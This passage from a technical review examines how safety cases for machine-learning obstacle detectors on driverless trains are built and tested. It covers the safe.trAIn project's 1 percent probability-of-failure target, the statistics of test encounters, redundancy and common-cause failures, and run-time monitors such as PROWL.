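| 2 m² rectangle, low contrast, by day | German field experiments | 500 m (median) | 95 km/h |
| 2 m² rectangle, higher contrast, at night | German field experiments | 180 m (median) | 57 km/h |
| Adult-sized target | Russian field experiments | 323 m (mean) | 77 km/h |
| Child-sized target | Russian field experiments | 186 m (mean) | 58 km/h |
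| Tree | Japanese accident statistics | 60 m (median) | 33 km/h |
| Fallen rock | Japanese accident statistics | 30 m (median) | 23 km/h |

The Japanese distances come from accidents, so they probably overrepresent obstacles that drivers saw too late. Tagiew and Balaji also warn that foreign data may not qualify under the regulation, which requires the reference system to operate in similar conditions.

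### How many collisions drivers avoid

Another way to measure drivers' performance is to analyse accidents. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in an undisclosed European region from January 2022 to January 2024. It estimated that drivers can avoid about 28 percent of collisions in good visibility (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent), but only 12 percent across all conditions.

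The survey by Rosić and colleagues looks much more favourable. They asked 68 Serbian drivers, with an average of 21.7 years of experience, about the dangerous events in their careers.

| Event | Collisions | Near misses | Near misses as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another train | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| Object that endangers the train | 27 | 54 | 67% |
| Level crossing | 69 | 217 | 76% |
| Person | 53 | 255 | 83% |
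| Large animal | 18 | 37 | 67% |
| All | 174 | 569 | 77% |

A near miss does not mean the driver prevented a collision, since the person may have stepped off the track. The collisions with people include suicides, which a driver can rarely prevent. The drivers answered from memory, and most gave exact numbers only for collisions with trains, landslides and people.

The 12 and 77 percent figures do not measure detection, because a driver can see someone, brake immediately and still hit them, and this appears in the table as a collision. "As good as the driver" is a reasonable principle, but it therefore does not yet give a number. A manufacturer could choose a demanding or a very lenient figure and find data to support either.

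### How safe.trAIn arrived at 1 percent

Meller and colleagues start from the finding that regional trains very rarely meet dangerous obstacles, apparently less than once a year. They therefore chose PFD over an hourly failure rate. The project's safety experts then analysed the risk with event trees. An event tree starts with an event, here an obstacle on the track, and branches wherever things could go differently. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that outcome. In its simplest form:

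accidents per year = encounters per year × chance that the obstacle stays in the way × PFD

Suppose a train has one encounter a year and half the obstacles stay in the way. A PFD of 1 percent then gives one accident per train in 200 years, or one every two years in a fleet of 100 trains. The analyst has to decide whether that rate is acceptable and, if not, adjust the PFD. The project arrived at 1 percent, but Meller and colleagues' derivation omits the frequencies and probabilities used, so an outsider cannot check the calculation.

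Zeller presents the same figure as a comparison with a reference system, where the target is "overall as good as driver", and attributes it to ATO-Risk and further analysis. The two accounts are compatible if the experts set the acceptable risk at the level drivers achieve today. In that case, though, the 1 percent depends on how well drivers perform, and there is little evidence on that.

The Serbian survey allows a rough check on how rare dangerous obstacles are. The 68 drivers had about 1,480 years of experience in total and reported 743 events, or about one every two years per driver. If a driver spends 1,000 hours a year at the controls and a train runs for 5,000, the train would have about 2.5 such events a year. About one of these would involve a person, while an object or another train would endanger the train once every three years. Serbian lines may differ from German ones, and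 not every near miss is a demand on the detector. Still, the assumption of less than one encounter a year seems reasonable for large objects but doubtful for people.

### Does 1 percent amount to SIL 2?

Meller and colleagues equate a PFD of 1 percent with safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and say that this agrees with ATO-Risk. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has a table for functions that are needed at most once a year. SIL 1 covers PFDs from 1 percent up to 10 percent, and SIL 2 covers those from 0.1 percent up to, but not including, 1 percent. Read strictly, the table therefore puts a PFD of exactly 1 percent in SIL 1. A requirement of "below 1 percent" would fall in SIL 2, at the upper limit of that range. If a train meets people on the track more than once a year, the table does not apply to the function of detecting them.

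Railway engineers usually work with failures per hour instead. With one encounter a year and 5,000 operating hours, a PFD of 1 percent gives

(1 / 5,000) × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ missed obstacles per hour.

EN 50129 assigns SIL 2 to rates from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, so this rate falls under SIL 1. It would fall within the SIL 2 range only if the train had an encounter less than once every two years. It is 20 times the regulation's design target of 10⁻⁷ for accidents that kill a few people, although that target applies only where a failure leads directly to the accident. Before accepting SIL 2, the assessor would need to see the encounter rate the project assumed.

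Rosić and colleagues want the technical side of the system to reach at least the same safety integrity level (SIL) as other onboard control equipment, and they discuss SIL 4. In IEC 61508's table, SIL 4 requires a probability of failure on demand below 0.01 percent, which is a hundred times stricter than safe.trAIn's target. They acknowledge that this is difficult, since some standards advise against using AI above SIL 1.

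Even meeting the rate would not be enough for a SIL, because a good test result does not replace the required measures against systematic faults.

**PFD and recall.** Zeller equates PFD with 1 minus recall, as do Meller and colleagues. In conventional systems, engineers mostly calculate PFD for hardware that may have broken since its last inspection, such as a stuck valve, but a network can miss a person without being broken. The equation still makes sense if PFD means the chance of a miss in an encounter picked at random from those the train will have. The recall must then be that of the whole obstacle detection system, because a network may detect a person while the track recognition places them on the neighbouring track, and the train will not brake. A second sensor may also detect what the camera network misses, so combining channels could bring the system's PFD below 1 percent even if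 no single detector achieves that.

### One encounter, many images

Developers usually measure recall per image or per marked object, while the safety target applies to whole encounters with an obstacle. A train approaching a person at 120 km/h from 800 m away takes 24 seconds to reach them and records 240 images at ten a second. If the detector misses the person in all 168 images taken beyond 240 m and finds them in all 72 taken closer, its recall per image is 30 percent. The encounter is a success if the requirement is to match a driver who sees a person at 240 m, but a failure if the requirement is to stop before reaching the person, which takes about 790 m.

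Conversely, a test set full of people near the train can produce a recall of 99 percent per image for a detector that finds nobody early enough. Neither figure can replace the other, and a safety case has to state how far away an obstacle must be detected for the detection to count. Zeller gives part of the answer in his talk, where he says the project would judge hits and misses against the definition of the safety function and measure recall on a set of scenarios, using validation data with known correct answers. He gives no measured PFD there. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* argues for a performance measure designed for main-line trains and offers a preliminary one for obstacle detection.

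### How many encounters a test needs

If the true PFD is 1 percent, the chance of n independent encounters without a miss is 0.99ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5 percent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

That makes 299 encounters. If the test plan allows one miss, the condition becomes 0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, and the tester needs 473. A detector that only just meets the target will nearly always fail such a test, so it has to be considerably better:

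| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true PFD is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true PFD is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The tester must choose the row of the table before the test starts. Planning 299 encounters and adding another 174 whenever there is one miss raises the chance that a detector with a PFD of exactly 1 percent passes from 5 to 7.6 percent. Showing that the PFD is below 0.01 percent, the SIL 4 limit, takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

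**Independence.** Thirty seconds of film at ten images a second contain 300 images. If they all show one man in an orange jacket and the detector finds him every time, the formula seems to confirm a PFD below 1 percent, yet the test has covered only one person. Consecutive images share the person, clothes, background and light, so the detector tends to get them all right or all wrong. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

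effective number of images = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of images in the encounter and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 240 images and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about two. Separate encounters can be related as well, for example when a test team drives towards the same dummy twenty times on one afternoon.

Public data do not help much. Tagiew and colleagues counted only seven open railway datasets with annotated people from 2019 to 2023, all relatively small, and saw no significant growth. The datasets are also image collections, so they contain far fewer independent encounters than images.

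**Matching the operational design domain (ODD).** The formula also assumes that the test encounters are a random sample of those the train will have in service. A good average can hide poor performance in one condition. If a tenth of all encounters happen at night and the detector misses 8 percent of those but only 0.2 percent by day, its overall PFD is 0.98 percent, which meets the target. Claiming 1 percent for night as well requires 299 night encounters.

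The ODD specifies which conditions to test, but testers also need to know how often each occurs. Test teams often deliberately pick difficult cases, which is a good way to find faults. To estimate the PFD from such a test, they must calculate the miss rate for each condition and weight it by that condition's share of real encounters.

Collecting the encounters in normal service would be slow but possible. If each train had one encounter per year, 100 trains with a driver on board and the detector running in the background would take about three years to collect 299 encounters. These would be representative, at least for those lines. But a new version of the network would be a different detector, and the team could reuse the evidence only if it had kept recordings to run the new version on.

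### What simulated tests can add

Tests on real track are scarce. *Simulation-based system tests* (2024), from the German rail sector's digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, describes them as complex, slow and costly because there are few test tracks and safety standards are high. Engineers also cannot put a real child in front of a moving train. In a simulation, they can repeat such a scene many times and know exactly where the child is in every image. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the colour of a coat or the angle of the sun, to find the point at which the detector starts to fail.

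Zeller describes safe.trAIn's virtual test field, where software sets up the computers for a chosen scenario, installs the obstacle detection system, runs the test and then removes everything. The software also stores the cases the network handled badly so that developers can use them to improve the network. This is efficient for development, but once developers have trained the network on a failed scenario, they can no longer count that scenario as independent test evidence.

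The main limit of simulated testing is that simulated images differ from real ones, for instance in noise, lens flare, wet surfaces or the way clothes hang. Zeller calls this the "reality gap" and lists it among the concerns a safety case must address, but he does not measure it in his talk. Passing 299 simulated encounters shows that a detector's PFD is below 1 percent only for simulated encounters. The detector may do worse on real ones, or better if artificial people are harder for the network to detect.

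Engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by recreating real encounters in the simulator and comparing the results pair by pair. To show with 95 percent confidence that the two disagree in at most 1 percent of encounters, they need 299 pairs without a disagreement. Simulation therefore does not remove the need for real encounters. Fewer would be enough if the engineers could show that the detector responds to distance, light and contrast in the same way in simulation as in reality, but the assessor would then have to accept that assumption as well. For the 1 percent claim, a simulation that reveals a weakness is currently more convincing evidence than one that reveals none.

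### Why needless braking also counts

A recall target only makes sense together with a limit on false alarms. A detector that raises the alarm at every image has a recall of 100 percent and a PFD of zero, but the train could never run. Developers can usually raise recall by accepting less certain detections, but this also produces more false alarms.

Rosić and colleagues explain why the railway's usual rule of assuming the worst does not work well for obstacle detection. Emergency braking carries its own risks, including derailment, and without staff on board it takes much longer to get a stopped train moving again. Most things near the track also do not require the train to stop. Drivers told the researchers that they only sound the horn for a railway worker on the track, who is trained to step aside, but start braking early for a small child. To do the same, the system has to classify the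 objects it detects and follow their movement.

Suppose the operator tolerates one needless emergency stop in 1,000 hours. At 36,000 images an hour, that allows one false alarm in 36 million images. With one real encounter in 5,000 hours, there would be five needless stops for each justified one. But this target is much easier to test than the PFD, because ordinary running on an empty track provides the evidence. About 3,000 hours without a false alarm would show with 95 percent confidence that the target is met, and ten trains would collect those hours in about three weeks.

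Rosić and colleagues propose introducing learned detectors widely on attended driverless trains (GoA3) first, so that the systems can improve before they run without staff. This would produce plenty of data on false alarms, but it would be less useful for finding missed obstacles, because nobody else is watching the track. In a GoA2 trial, a driver is also watching, so the developers could compare the detector with the driver.

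## How far can redundancy and independent checks carry the safety argument?

Redundancy helps to meet the 1 percent target only if the detectors miss different obstacles. Independent checks can remove the need to trust the network for some of its outputs, such as the course of the track. They are much less effective when the network misses a person, because there is then no detection to check.

### What shared causes do to redundancy

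Suppose a train has two channels, each with its own sensor and detector, and brakes if either reports an obstacle. Each channel misses 5 percent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of encounters. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. That cause defeats both channels in 0.5 percent of encounters, and their other misses still coincide by chance in 0.2 percent:

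0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.70%

The table repeats the calculation for other shares and for a third channel of the same quality.

| Share of each channel's misses with a common cause | Both of two channels miss | All of three channels miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |

Two channels no longer meet the 1 percent target once about a sixth of their misses have a common cause. Adding a third channel helps little at that point, because it removes only the misses that coincide by chance.

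Shared causes of missed detections are easy to find on a railway. Fog degrades all the cameras and the lidar at once. A bush can hide a person from every sensor on the front of the train, because the sensors all face along the track from nearly the same place.

Small size in the image also affects every network that uses the camera. In its final report on safe.trAIn, Fraunhofer's project team tested one of the project's person detectors on public railway images. The detector found only 849 of 4,995 pedestrians, or 17 percent. This result is less alarming because the images include crowded streets and people far from the track. The team assumed that a detector should find anyone at least 36 pixels tall but might be allowed to miss people under 30 pixels. With the 60° lens from the pixel table, an adult is less than 30 pixels tall beyond about 200 m.

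Networks can also share gaps in their training data. Meller and colleagues report that safe.trAIn's networks learned from public data such as OSDaR23 and from Siemens recordings that the partners shared. If those images contain hardly anyone lying on the track, networks with different designs may all miss such a person.

Testers can measure the dependence by counting joint misses, but this takes many encounters. The smallest test for the 1 percent target has 299. Over that many encounters, joint misses would average about 0.7 if the two channels above were independent and 2.1 if a tenth of their misses had a common cause, so testers could barely distinguish the two cases. Over 3,000 encounters, the averages would be 7.5 and 21.

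### The Bremen assessment for freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) bases its risk calculation on independent channels. It covers GoA4 freight trains that run on open lines at up to 120 km/h and use only cameras to detect obstacles.

In this design, the basic module has two channels, one using conventional image processing without AI and the other using a neural network. Each has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. A voter compares the two results and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both channels report an obstacle but at different distances, the voter uses the shorter distance. If they disagree for long, it reports a fault. The complete system has three such modules and a second voter, which brakes the train as soon as the modules disagree.

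The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The researchers set the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they associate with SIL 3, reasoning that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. Their fault tree traces the hazard back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In one branch, the channels disagree and a brief hardware fault stops the voter from handling the disagreement safely. In another, both channels fail together, through their sensors or their image recognition. The tree leaves out design faults in the ordinary hardware and software, because the researchers require development to SIL 4, but it includes obstacles that the network has never learned to recognise.

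**Estimating what the network has not learned.** To look for such obstacles, the researchers propose grouping all the images that the network classifies as obstacles. Two images belong to the same group if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's answer. A tester then draws random obstacle images from a large database until every group has appeared at least once. Working out how many draws this takes is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of picture cards.

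The tester next supposes that the network misses one more kind of obstacle and calculates how many draws would probably reveal it. If this kind makes up one in 1,000 obstacles, for example, 2,995 independent draws have a 95 percent chance of including it. If no such obstacle turns up, the tester concludes with 95 percent confidence that the network misses no kind of obstacle that common.

The conclusion depends on how well the database covers the situations a train may meet. If it contains no image of a person under a grey tarpaulin, no amount of sampling will produce one. Gleirscher and colleagues also do not apply the method to a trained network, and they leave a detailed estimate of its cost to later work.

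The researchers use explanations to test whether the two channels work independently. For each test image, an algorithm finds the pixels essential to each channel's result, and a statistical test (chi-squared) checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

This test does not reliably show whether two channels will miss the same people. Two good channels will have related essential pixels because both rely on the pixels that show the person. Two channels that rely on different pixels can still both miss someone who is too small or half hidden. Counting joint misses is more direct, but it needs the large number of encounters described above.

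**The resulting hazard rate.** For the calculation, Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles. They read the published results as showing that neither kind of channel currently gets below 2 percent. With independent channels, a module misses 0.04² = 0.16 percent. They also assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice in 24 hours:

one module: (2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

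three modules: (2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The published figure for the single module is 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from these inputs, but either figure is far above the tolerable rate. The three-module figure is about 1/300 of that rate. The full model also includes faults in the sensors and voters, which matter very little compared with the misses in image recognition.

The result depends almost entirely on all six channels failing independently. At two encounters a day, a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means that all six can miss the same obstacle in only 1.2 of every million encounters. At most one in about 33,000 of a channel's misses can therefore have a cause that also defeats the other five. If the share were a tenth, as in the example above, the hazard rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 3,000 times the tolerable rate. Showing the required joint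 miss rate directly would take 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss, or about 3,400 years for one train.

The assumed rate of two encounters a day includes degraded images, but it is still far higher than the one a year or less that safe.trAIn assumed. With one encounter in 5,000 operating hours, it would be acceptable for all six channels to miss the same 0.05 percent of obstacles, and for one in 80 of a channel's misses to have a common cause. These limits are still demanding, but no longer unrealistic.

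Gleirscher and colleagues consider one cause that could make several channels fail together, bad weather. They argue that the sensors can detect it themselves, because thick fog produces a series of identical, shapeless images, and snow or sand looks like white noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, and the train would stop. This check works for thick fog, but thinner fog can hide a person 300 m away while leaving the nearby track visible, so the images would pass.

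Six channels would also cause more needless braking, which the researchers do not calculate. If each channel raised one false alarm in 1,000 hours and the alarms were independent, the train would stop needlessly about once every 167 hours. Independent channels are less likely to all miss the same obstacle, but their false alarms add up.

Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, such as a broken camera. When a network misses an obstacle, the failure is systematic, so their calculation cannot support certification under the railway standards alone. They therefore use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows the risk model to include failures that remain after imperfect training. On that basis they call the function "already certifiable today". In Europe, a manufacturer would still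 have to persuade an assessor that ANSI/UL 4600 is suitable for a railway.

### Where the limit of 120 km/h comes from

The speed limit comes from an earlier technical report, *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, by two of the same researchers, Haxthausen and Peleska, and Lecomte of the French company CLEARSY. They concluded that autonomous freight trains, metros and trams could be certified, but that convincing safety assurance for high-speed passenger trains was not yet feasible, because obstacle detection in the state of the art they reviewed worked reliably only up to 120 km/h.

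Gleirscher and colleagues describe the limit slightly differently, writing that nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on trains faster than 120 km/h. On this account, the limit reflects the available evidence, and better tests or sensors could raise it. The limit also does not mean that every slower train could be certified. The Bremen team's tolerable hazard rate assumes that few people are on board, so it would not apply to a regional passenger train, even one that runs no faster than a freight train.

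The technical report's other main idea is to separate the conventional parts of the train control system strictly from the AI. In Haxthausen and colleagues' design, a conventional core handles decisions such as when to change operating mode. Engineers can model this core formally and certify it under the existing railway standards. If the train loses a function it needs for full autonomy, the core can slow it down, switch it to remote control or leave it for a driver to collect. This separation confines the unsolved part of the safety argument to perception but doesn't help solve it.

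### The architecture of safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn engineers also relied on differences between channels, but used more kinds of sensor. Meller and colleagues describe paths through the system that combine cameras or lidar with detectors, some learned and some conventional. The engineers chose one path for its performance, for instance, and another because it was easier to explain. They recorded the strengths of each path in a "capability matrix", whose criteria include explainability.

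A lidar path without AI avoids several of the shared causes above. It uses no training data, and it does not depend on contrast between a person's clothes and the ballast. But beyond the lidar's range, detection relies largely on the camera paths alone.

The safety gained from the extra paths depends on how the fusion combines their detections. If the two channels from the example, each with a 5 percent miss rate, are independent, accepting a detection from either one gives a joint miss rate of 0.25 percent. Requiring both to agree raises the miss rate to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent, worse than either channel alone. Because the prototype mixed the two rules, an assessor would need to know which rule applies to which objects and distances before giving credit for redundancy.

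The fusion also carries each path's uncertainty forward. The Kalman filter does this for an object's position. The engineers used the Dempster-Shafer method for whether the object exists and what it is. This method combines evidence from several sources and can represent a source's partial or total lack of information. For example, if a lidar receives no echo from 600 m away, that should count as no information rather than as evidence that the track is clear.

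Two run-time monitors check the fusion itself. The Late Fusion Monitor, outside the data path, checks that the fusion's results meet specified conditions. The High Level Supervisor, inside the path, checks whether the fusion's list of objects makes sense and changes plausibly over time. A supervisor of this kind can raise an alarm if a person tracked for two seconds suddenly vanishes from the list, but not if the person was never on it. A monitor that used explanations of individual detections to diagnose the network while it runs would have the same problem.

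Meller and colleagues count the analysis of these "non-conventional redundancies" among the main supports of their safety strategy. They also analysed in detail the possible faults of the camera, two of the fusion stages and the track recognition. But in their account of the architecture they give no figure for how often the paths miss the same obstacle. Without that figure, nobody can say whether the combined system meets the 1 percent target, which they derive partly from a 1993 estimate that drivers fail 1 percent of the time. The project did demonstrate a way to organise dissimilar channels in a prototype.

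### Checking the network's output against the track's geometry

A different approach is to have a conventional program check the network's answer. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) describes a study of this idea for the International Union of Railways (UIC). The network proposes an answer, for example that the track ahead is free, and an independent safety controller checks it against rules about the track's path, gauge, parallelism and curvature. Safety would rest on the controller alone, so nobody would have to justify how the network works inside. CLEARSY built a proof of concept with U-Net, a common network for marking regions in images, but its summary contains no test figures.

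The idea is attractive for track recognition because rails have a known spacing and limited curvature. With the 10° lens from the pixel table, rails 1.435 m apart should appear about 330 pixels apart at 100 m and 42 pixels apart at 790 m. If the network marks two lines that cross, spread apart or bend more sharply than any real curve, a short conventional program can reject them. Engineers can develop and review that program under EN 50716 like any other railway software.

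Even here the rules do not catch every error. On a line with several tracks, the neighbouring track has the same gauge and nearly the same curvature, so a network that marks the wrong track would pass the geometric checks unless the controller also has a map and the train's accurate position.

The check is much weaker against a missed person. If a camera is 3 m above the middle of a straight track and an adult 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide stands between the rails at distance d, the person hides the ground behind them out to 2.3 × d from the camera, where the hidden strip is widest, at about 1.15 m. The rails are 1.435 m apart, so both remain visible along their whole length. The network can therefore miss the person but still mark both rails perfectly, and the controller will find nothing wrong.

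Someone lying across the rails would hide part of them from view, and the controller could reject a rail marking with a gap. The incomplete markings that Giannico and colleagues saw on occupied track would then be a useful warning, but their software fills such gaps with the last valid marking, which would hide it. A network that had learned to continue rails across short gaps would also hide the warning.

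The general reason for this weakness is that no rule limits where a person can stand, whereas geometry limits where a track can run and so lets the controller test a claim about the track's position. To check a claim that nobody is there, the controller needs its own evidence, such as lidar echoes showing that the ground is clear. It is then a second detector with its own range and missed detections, and the dependence problem returns. CLEARSY's claim that the network needs no justification is therefore plausible for the shape of the track, but nothing in its summary supports extending the claim to people.

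### A formal model for shunting

The German research project KI-LOK examined the control system around a learned detector, for trains moving in a shunting yard. Its researchers modelled the steering, the AI perception and the yard in B, a mathematical language for specifying systems. They then used model checking, in which software checks whether any situation the model can reach breaks a safety rule. This let them show that the complete system is safe under certain assumptions.

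This is strong evidence about the control logic. It can reveal, for instance, that the train might start moving between a detection and the brake command, a fault that testers could easily overlook. But the model contains no images, so it cannot show that a real network recognises a person. If the proof assumes that perception reports every obstacle in time, that assumption becomes a requirement on the detector and needs other evidence to support it.

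The researchers therefore also simulated journeys in which the AI makes mistakes, to estimate how likely certain errors are. They provisionally required at least 99.9 percent of journeys between two points in the yard to be safe. That limit allows one unsafe journey in 1,000, or one every 20 days on average in a yard with 50 such journeys a day. The simulation helps show how detector errors affect the whole system, but its results depend on the error rates the researchers put in.

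Such an argument is easier to make for shunting because the trains move slowly and the area is limited. A similar model for a main line would need assumptions about detection at several hundred metres.

### Recognising unfamiliar objects at run time

A run-time monitor can also check for inputs that the developers did not plan for. *Finding Dino* (Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2024) presents PROWL, a method that marks objects that do not belong to any class expected in the operational design domain. Fraunhofer researchers developed PROWL partly within safe.trAIn.

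PROWL uses DINOv2, a foundation model that learned from 142 million images without labels and turns each part of an image into a list of numbers describing its appearance. The developers choose a few examples of each expected class, often between 5 and 20, and store their descriptions as prototypes. For a new image, PROWL finds the most similar prototype for every pixel. With s as the similarity to that prototype, the pixel's unfamiliarity is

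1 − (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

where s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest similarities. By default, PROWL marks a pixel as unknown if the result exceeds 0.55. If s_min and s_max come from the same image, as the formula suggests, the least familiar pixel in every image scores 1, even on an ordinary empty track. PROWL therefore works better with CutLER, a second model that outlines whole objects in the foreground. If most pixels within an outline are unknown, PROWL marks the whole object as unknown.

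No public railway images with unexpected objects existed, so the researchers used a generative model to add objects to images from RailSem19, a public dataset filmed from trains and trams. The table gives the results as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the marked and true regions divided by the total area they cover together.

| Test images | IoU without object outlines | IoU with object outlines |
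|---|---|---|
| Railway, painted-in objects | 8.0 | 83.3 |
| Road, mostly large real objects | 38.5 | 75.2 |
| Road, small real obstacles at various distances | 6.8 | 49.2 |
| Sea, obstacles on the water | 62.4 | 73.3 |

Without the outlines, PROWL marked vegetation and buildings on the railway as unknown because they were not among its expected classes. With them, its railway score is the highest in the table, but painted-in objects may be easier to separate from the background than real ones. Its score is much lower on the small road obstacles, which are closer to what a train has to find at a distance. PROWL also had failures in very dark images. All these scores measure areas of pixels, so they do not give the share of encountered obstacles that PROWL would find.

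Whether PROWL flags a person the main detector has missed depends mostly on its list of expected classes. The railway version had six classes: train car, platform, rail, fence, person and pole. Because "person" is on the list, PROWL raises no alarm for an unfamiliar object if it works as intended and classifies the missed person's pixels correctly.

Fraunhofer's team also tried PROWL on images from the project's own test track, where it marked a person, a car and a shopping trolley as unknown. The team shows example images but gives no detection rates. It explains that the prototypes came from real objects, which often did not match the dummies used on the test track. PROWL may therefore have marked the person as unknown because the dummy looked unnatural, and it might not have done so for a real person. It also marked a small signal between the tracks, because signals were not on the list.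 Developers have to describe the ordinary surroundings completely before they can use the alarm, or trains would keep braking for such signals.

PROWL could still help find missed people if engineers used its class labels as well as its alarm. When it labels part of the track "person" and the main detector reports nobody, the system could slow the train. PROWL would then be another detection channel, and its developers would have to measure how often it misses the same people as the main detector. Its independence is not certain, since safe.trAIn's detector for large objects also relies on foundation models and may fail in some of the same cases.

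## What does a safety case for a learned obstacle detector contain?

The safe.trAIn team designed a safety case with two levels. One document covers the whole obstacle detection system and follows EN 50129. Below it, each learned component has its own argument, in which engineers show how they dealt with 22 known problems of machine learning. The team filled in parts of this safety case but could not show that four of the 22 problems were under control.

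### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case starts with a broad claim, here that the system is acceptably safe within its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers divide this claim into narrower ones until a test report, a review or an analysis can support each of them. At system level, Meller and colleagues kept the structure that EN 50129 prescribes and added material on machine learning, the results of the component arguments, and a table of the steps required in each phase of the AI life cycle. They expect a machine-learning safety case to contain more uncertainty than a conventional one and to rely on relative instead of absolute evidence. Engineers can prove that conventional software always issues a brake command after a certain input, but they can usually show only how often a detector succeeded in a particular set of tests.

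The strategy has five pillars:

| Pillar | What the engineers have to show | Examples from safe.trAIn |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | They adapted the development process to machine learning and dealt with every AI safety concern | ODD description, list of concerns |
| Non-conventional redundancy | Different sensors, detectors and processing paths make up for each other's failures | Architecture, capability matrix |
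| Understanding of causes | The system does the right things for the right reasons | Saliency maps of individual components |
| Testing | Tests of components, of their integration and of the whole system cover enough situations | Virtual test field with real and artificial images |
| Monitoring in operation | The system stays safe after approval | Monitors for the fusion and for unfamiliar objects |

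Meller and colleagues want the pillars to compensate for each other's weaknesses, which works only if those weaknesses differ. Tests rarely include very unusual situations, for example, so monitoring would have to recognise them in operation. The project could not show that its monitoring does this reliably, so testing and monitoring share a weakness.

The team drew the arguments for the learned components in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents a safety argument as a tree. A goal such as "the labels are accurate enough" is at the top, with narrower goals below it, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. An assessor can follow a branch down and quickly see where evidence is missing. The assessor still has to judge whether meeting the narrower goals is enough to meet the goal above them, because the diagram does not prove this.

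### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

The component arguments follow a method called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, start from the difference between what a system should do and what its developers have specified. Developers do not choose a network's parameters themselves, and they cannot describe every situation on an open line in advance. Testing alone would take impractically many samples. The researchers therefore propose listing the known ways machine learning can make a system unsafe, which they call AI safety concerns, and showing that each is under control.

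The method has four steps:

1. Engineers identify the concerns that apply to their system. If they use no artificial images, for instance, they can leave out problems with synthetic data.
2. They break each concern down into goals for the particular use. "Lack of robustness" becomes a question about fog and heavy rain for a train, but not for a vehicle inside a factory.
3. They set verifiable requirements for each goal, so that anyone can answer yes or no to whether the system meets them.
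4. They apply metrics and mitigation measures over the whole life cycle. If a result falls short, they correct the problem and measure again.

For the last step, the safe.trAIn partners implemented 20 metrics for performance, robustness, explainability and data quality. For each metric, they wrote a fact sheet that describes its limits and the concerns it relates to.

### Inaccurate labels as an example

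Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the method on the network that marks the train's track. Annotators label each pixel in its training images as part of that track or not. If one annotator marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track, the network learns from contradictory examples.

A network can tolerate many random annotation errors. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the network is more likely to learn them. For example, if annotators always stopped marking the track 300 m ahead, the network could learn that tracks end there.

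The researchers break the concern down into three goals with five verifiable requirements:

| Goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling process produces accurate labels | The process follows established quality guidelines | Documented guidelines |
| | Annotators know the guidelines | Results of a knowledge test |
| Engineers have checked the labels' accuracy and its effect on the network | Inspectors have reviewed more than x percent of the labels | Review report |
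| | Inaccurate labels change the network's score by at most ε | Comparison of two trained networks |
| Software finds inaccurate labels, and the team resolves them | Annotators revise, or the team removes, every image that scores below v | Results of an automatic label check |

To test the effect on the network, engineers train one copy on accurate labels and another on labels they have deliberately made worse. They then compare the two copies on separate, accurately labelled images:

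|score with accurate labels − score with inaccurate labels| ≤ ε

The score is the mean IoU, the same measure of overlap as in the PROWL tests. If the two copies score 0.90 and 0.88, the difference of 0.02 passes with ε = 0.03 but fails with ε = 0.01. The result applies to the network in the train only if engineers trained it and both copies in the same way.

The automatic check uses confident learning, a method that estimates which labels are probably wrong from another model's predictions. The quality of the check depends on that model, and the check may miss a systematic error if both models learned from it.

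Schnitzer and colleagues leave x, ε and v open because the right values depend on the use. The review requirement is also weak whatever the value of x, because a report that inspectors reviewed x percent of the labels satisfies it, however many errors they found and corrected. A limit on the error rate would be more informative. If inspectors check 1,000 randomly chosen labels and find no errors, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.3 percent of all labels are wrong.

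Even that would not protect against systematic errors in rare scenes. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a person lying across the track, and annotators always mark the track wrongly in those images. A random sample of 1,000 images has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them, so inspectors would have to sample rare situations separately.

Meller and colleagues report that the project turned these goals into a labelling process with manual inspections and automatic checks, and that Siemens also uses this process outside the project. Their description of the process includes no error rate for the finished labels. They used the track detector and one fusion stage to demonstrate how validation reports can be produced automatically.

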